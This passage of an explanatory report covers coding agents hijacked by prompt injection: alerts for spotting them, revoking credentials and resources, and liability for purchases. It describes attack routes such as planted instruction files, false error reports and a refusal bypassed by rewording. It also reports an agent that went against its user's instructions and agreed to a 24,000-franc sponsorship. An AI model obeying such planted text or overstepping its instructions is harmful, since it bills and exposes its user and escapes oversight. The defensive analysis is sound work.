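Billing records show paid servers and domains but not free hosting, and free hosting is enough to run a relay. She should also check any card she has given directly to a host, since those charges don't go through Stripe.

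DNS records show whether someone has added an address under the club's domain or redirected an existing one. Certificate authorities also publish most of the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can search by domain name. A search for the club's name could turn up a forgotten subdomain or a close imitation. Ordinary certificates don't name the domain's owner, so the search won't list every domain the agent bought, and she also needs to check her registrar accounts.

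### Two signals that don't depend on a refusal

A company with hundreds of developers can't read every transcript, so it needs automatic alerts. Baker argues that the alerts shouldn't rely on the model refusing, because Claude Code built the relay once the request was reworded. Baker's attack would leave two other traces on the computer.

One possible sign of a hijacked agent is a change to its instruction file by another program. Monitoring software can record which program made the change. This can help detect malware already on the machine, but it misses several other ways to take over an agent. An attacker who hijacks the agent with a false error report doesn't change the file. If hostile instructions come with a downloaded repository, the program that writes them is the same one that downloads harmless projects, so its identity doesn't reveal the attack. The check also misses an agent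 tricked into editing its own instructions. Developers edit these files too, so an alert for every outside change would produce many false alarms.

The other trace is a mismatch between the task and the files or services the agent touched. It is easy to see in Baker's test because a revenue table needs no web server. It would be much harder to see if the agent had been asked to get the booking site working, because that task could justify a new database, account or domain.

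Agents also stray from their tasks without outside interference, as they did in the *SNARE* tests. An alert based on this gap is therefore a reason to review the session, not proof that an outsider has hijacked the agent. Such an alert can also miss a hijack in which every step fits the task, as in some of the attacks that Hegelich and colleagues built.

A search found no published field test of either signal. Baker's evidence is a vendor's own demonstration. The closest evidence on whether comparing actions with requests works comes from Anthropic's tests of auto mode, but Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the tests measure a check made before the action, not an alert afterwards.

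Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that knowledge of the signatures and behaviour of attacking agents is "almost entirely lacking". They studied agents that attackers run themselves, and warn that these can blend in with the legitimate agents on a network. This problem is probably worse with hijacked agents, because a hijacked agent is one of those legitimate agents. The researchers recommend building decoy systems to learn how attacking agents behave, and giving agents identifiers that other systems can verify.

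The incidents of July 2026 offer some evidence from outside demonstrations, though it concerns a more traditional kind of alarm. Unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security team, but two organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into had noticed nothing. A small phishing page might not move enough data to attract attention.

### Shutting things down

The secretary should first stop the agent and remove the planted instruction. Codex loads its global instruction file in every session, so it could build the relay again if the instruction stayed there. She should then cancel the credentials that can create new resources before deleting the resources themselves. Using the same agent for the cleanup would be risky until she knows what misled it.

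| Resource | What ends at once | What persists | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's token for a provider | New orders through Stripe, once the owner removes the link to that provider | Resources the agent has already created, and copied keys that still work | The owner or the provider |
| Token the agent made from another token | That token's access, once someone cancels it; cancelling only the original may have no effect on it | Anything the agent created with it | The owner, after finding it, or the provider |
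| Identity assertion | The credentials that one service issued for that user through that agent company, once the service acts on the revocation message | Resources already created, and access to other services | The agent company sends the message and the service carries it out |
| Temporary account | Nothing until it expires, unless someone deletes its contents sooner | Data already sent elsewhere | Cloudflare, automatically after 60 minutes, unless someone claims the account |
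| Claimed account | Further uploads with the agent's token, once the owner cancels it | The site, database and other resources | Whoever claimed the account, or Cloudflare |
| Paid domain | Most new visits, soon after the owner removes its DNS records | The registration, usually for a year, and the charge | The account holder or the registrar |
| Published package | New downloads from the registry, once it removes the package | Installed copies, and anything they have stolen or changed | The maintainer, within the registry's rules, or the registry |

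Replacing a key doesn't remove what an agent built with it. Stripe has a separate command for each job. One removes a service from a project and, according to Stripe, deletes the resource at the provider. The other replaces, or "rotates," a credential. Stripe tells developers who accidentally save a credentials file in a project's version history to rotate the credentials immediately, then delete the file from that history. Stripe says that rotation creates new keys at the provider and updates the stored copy, but it doesn't say whether the old key stops working. The owner should check this with the provider, because a thief may have a copy of the old key.

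In auth.md, cancelling an access token has a similarly limited effect. WorkOS states that the identity assertion remains valid, so the agent can exchange it for a new token. If the agent company sends a revocation message, however, the service checks the message's signature and cancels every credential it issued for that combination of user, agent company and service.

The message doesn't single out one agent, so if the secretary had two agents from the same company, it would cut both off from the service. The agent company also has to send a separate message to each service where the agent registered. WorkOS separately recommends that operators be able to revoke all of a customer's agent credentials at once during an incident.

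If the secretary finds an unwanted temporary account, she can use the claim link to take it over, inspect the site and take it down immediately, but this would also make her the owner and stop Cloudflare from deleting the account automatically. If she only wants the page gone, she can report it and let the account expire within the hour. If an outsider has already claimed the account, she can't delete the site herself and has to ask Cloudflare to act.

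An unwanted domain may be worth keeping until its registration ends. Removing its DNS records takes the site offline without letting anyone else register the name. Published packages are harder to contain, because people who have already installed one need a warning.

### Whose name is on the account

An agent can accept the terms of service itself, both in Stripe Projects and with a temporary Cloudflare account, so there may be no clear human signature. Someone could then dispute whether the user knew about the terms, though a user who later claims the account will find it harder to argue that they didn't.

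It is clearer who must pay the bill, because Stripe's terms hold the user responsible for an agent's purchases. The secretary may therefore owe Cloudflare for a domain she never wanted, even if she can prove that a stranger's text caused the agent to buy it.

An abuse complaint usually goes to the host or registrar, which can contact the account holder or suspend the service. ICANN's contract requires registrars to act on phishing reports backed by good evidence, so a domain may go offline before anyone finds out who ordered it. If the page belongs to an unclaimed temporary account, Cloudflare has no known customer to contact. If the domain is in the secretary's account, the complaint will probably reach her, and a copy of the transcript would help her explain what happened.

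These records identify the customer but not who is legally at fault. A single hijacked purchase can raise separate questions about whether the contract is binding, whether the bank must refund the payment and whether someone accessed a computer illegally. A search found no statute or court ruling from 2025 or 2026 that decides these questions for hijacked coding agents, so courts would have to apply more general rules.

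### A promise of 24,000 Swiss francs

An agent can commit its user to a large bill without having a payment method. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Before going to bed, he asked Tasklet, a personal assistant agent, to arrange it.

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, it had gone against Heyneman's original instructions and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

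The report mentions no court ruling on whether the promise was binding. Nothing suggests that an outsider had hijacked the agent, which seems to have exceeded its instructions. A spending limit like Stripe's would not have prevented this, because the agent was sending messages, not making payments. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, recommends letting an agent draft emails but requiring a person's approval before it sends them.

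The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows a program, which it calls an "electronic agent", to form a contract even if no person reviews its actions. The official commentary treats the program as its user's tool and generally holds the user responsible for the results. A seller can therefore reasonably argue that an AI agent's order is binding.

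This reasoning less clearly covers a program that disregards its instructions. The seller could argue that the message came from the user's agent and looked genuine. The user could reply that the seller knew it was negotiating with software, or should have asked whether anyone had approved such a large sum. A hijacked agent complicates this further, because the order reflects an outsider's wishes. Stripe users have at least agreed beforehand to be responsible for an agent's purchases, but the report describes no such agreement between Heyneman and the organisers.

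### Getting the money back

A payment dispute is about whether the user authorised the payment, which is a separate question from whether the purchase created a contract. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had the cardholder's actual or apparent authority. The secretary gave her agent permission to buy things, but not this domain, so courts would have to decide how that rule applies to software acting on text written by a stranger.

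*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, raises the broader problem of how payment law based on predictable behaviour can apply to AI systems that don't always behave the same way.

ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest warned on 22 September 2026, in a paper called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, that protections were falling behind the technology. The risks they identified include agents that ask for card details and enter them directly into websites, and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections, according to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026). The banks wrote that consumers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to contact when something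 goes wrong.

PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the paper's description of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". The banks also complained that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved. A purchase through Stripe Projects could involve the agent's developer, Stripe, the provider and the card company, but a conventional card dispute may not include the developer.

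InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that the banks want all parties to take part and liability to depend on where the risk or error entered. Under that principle, an agent developer might share the cost of a hijacked purchase. It could still be hard to decide where the error entered, since the attacker wrote the instructions, the agent followed them and the user may have switched off approval prompts. The banks also have a financial interest in how liability is assigned, because they handle disputes and sometimes bear the losses.

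PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that, to help settle these disputes, the banks call for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment. Such a record could show that the secretary asked for a table of fees and never mentioned a domain. It would be more convincing if the agent couldn't alter it.

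InfoCom reports that the banks' principles are voluntary and have no timetable for adoption. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* says the group plans another paper on how to put them into practice. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework on 1 September for the similar problem of establishing that a consumer gave an agent authority to make a purchase. It asked for comments by the end of that month.

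At least one card company, American Express, has offered more protection. An executive told American Banker that the company would cover errors involving an AI agent in purchases made with its agent payments kit (*Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*). It's unclear from the article whether that includes purchases by a hijacked agent, so customers would need to check the terms.

Users can keep their own evidence. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises them to save their instructions, spending limits, purchase approvals, receipts and messages from the seller. In a dispute, they should describe accurately what they authorised and what the agent did. For the secretary, that means saying that she gave the agent permission to buy services, but not this one.

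### Unauthorised access to computers

Even after a refund, someone may have broken computer-misuse law. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers intentional access without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. If an outsider hijacks the secretary's agent and uses it to enter another company's system, the outsider is the obvious suspect. The secretary would be in a weaker position if she saw the agent using a stranger's key and let it continue. Even if she committed no crime, she might be sued for carelessness.

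A user's permission may not be enough to authorise an agent's access to a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that its claim of unauthorised access was likely to succeed. Perplexity appealed, and the preliminary ruling doesn't settle the case.

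The same reasoning could apply to a coding agent that signs up through a browser at a service whose owner forbids agents. This is less of a concern with Stripe Projects or Cloudflare's temporary accounts, because Stripe and Cloudflare invite agents to use them. But that invitation doesn't cover running a malware relay, and an agent that logs in with a stranger's exposed token doesn't have the account owner's permission and probably doesn't have the provider's either.
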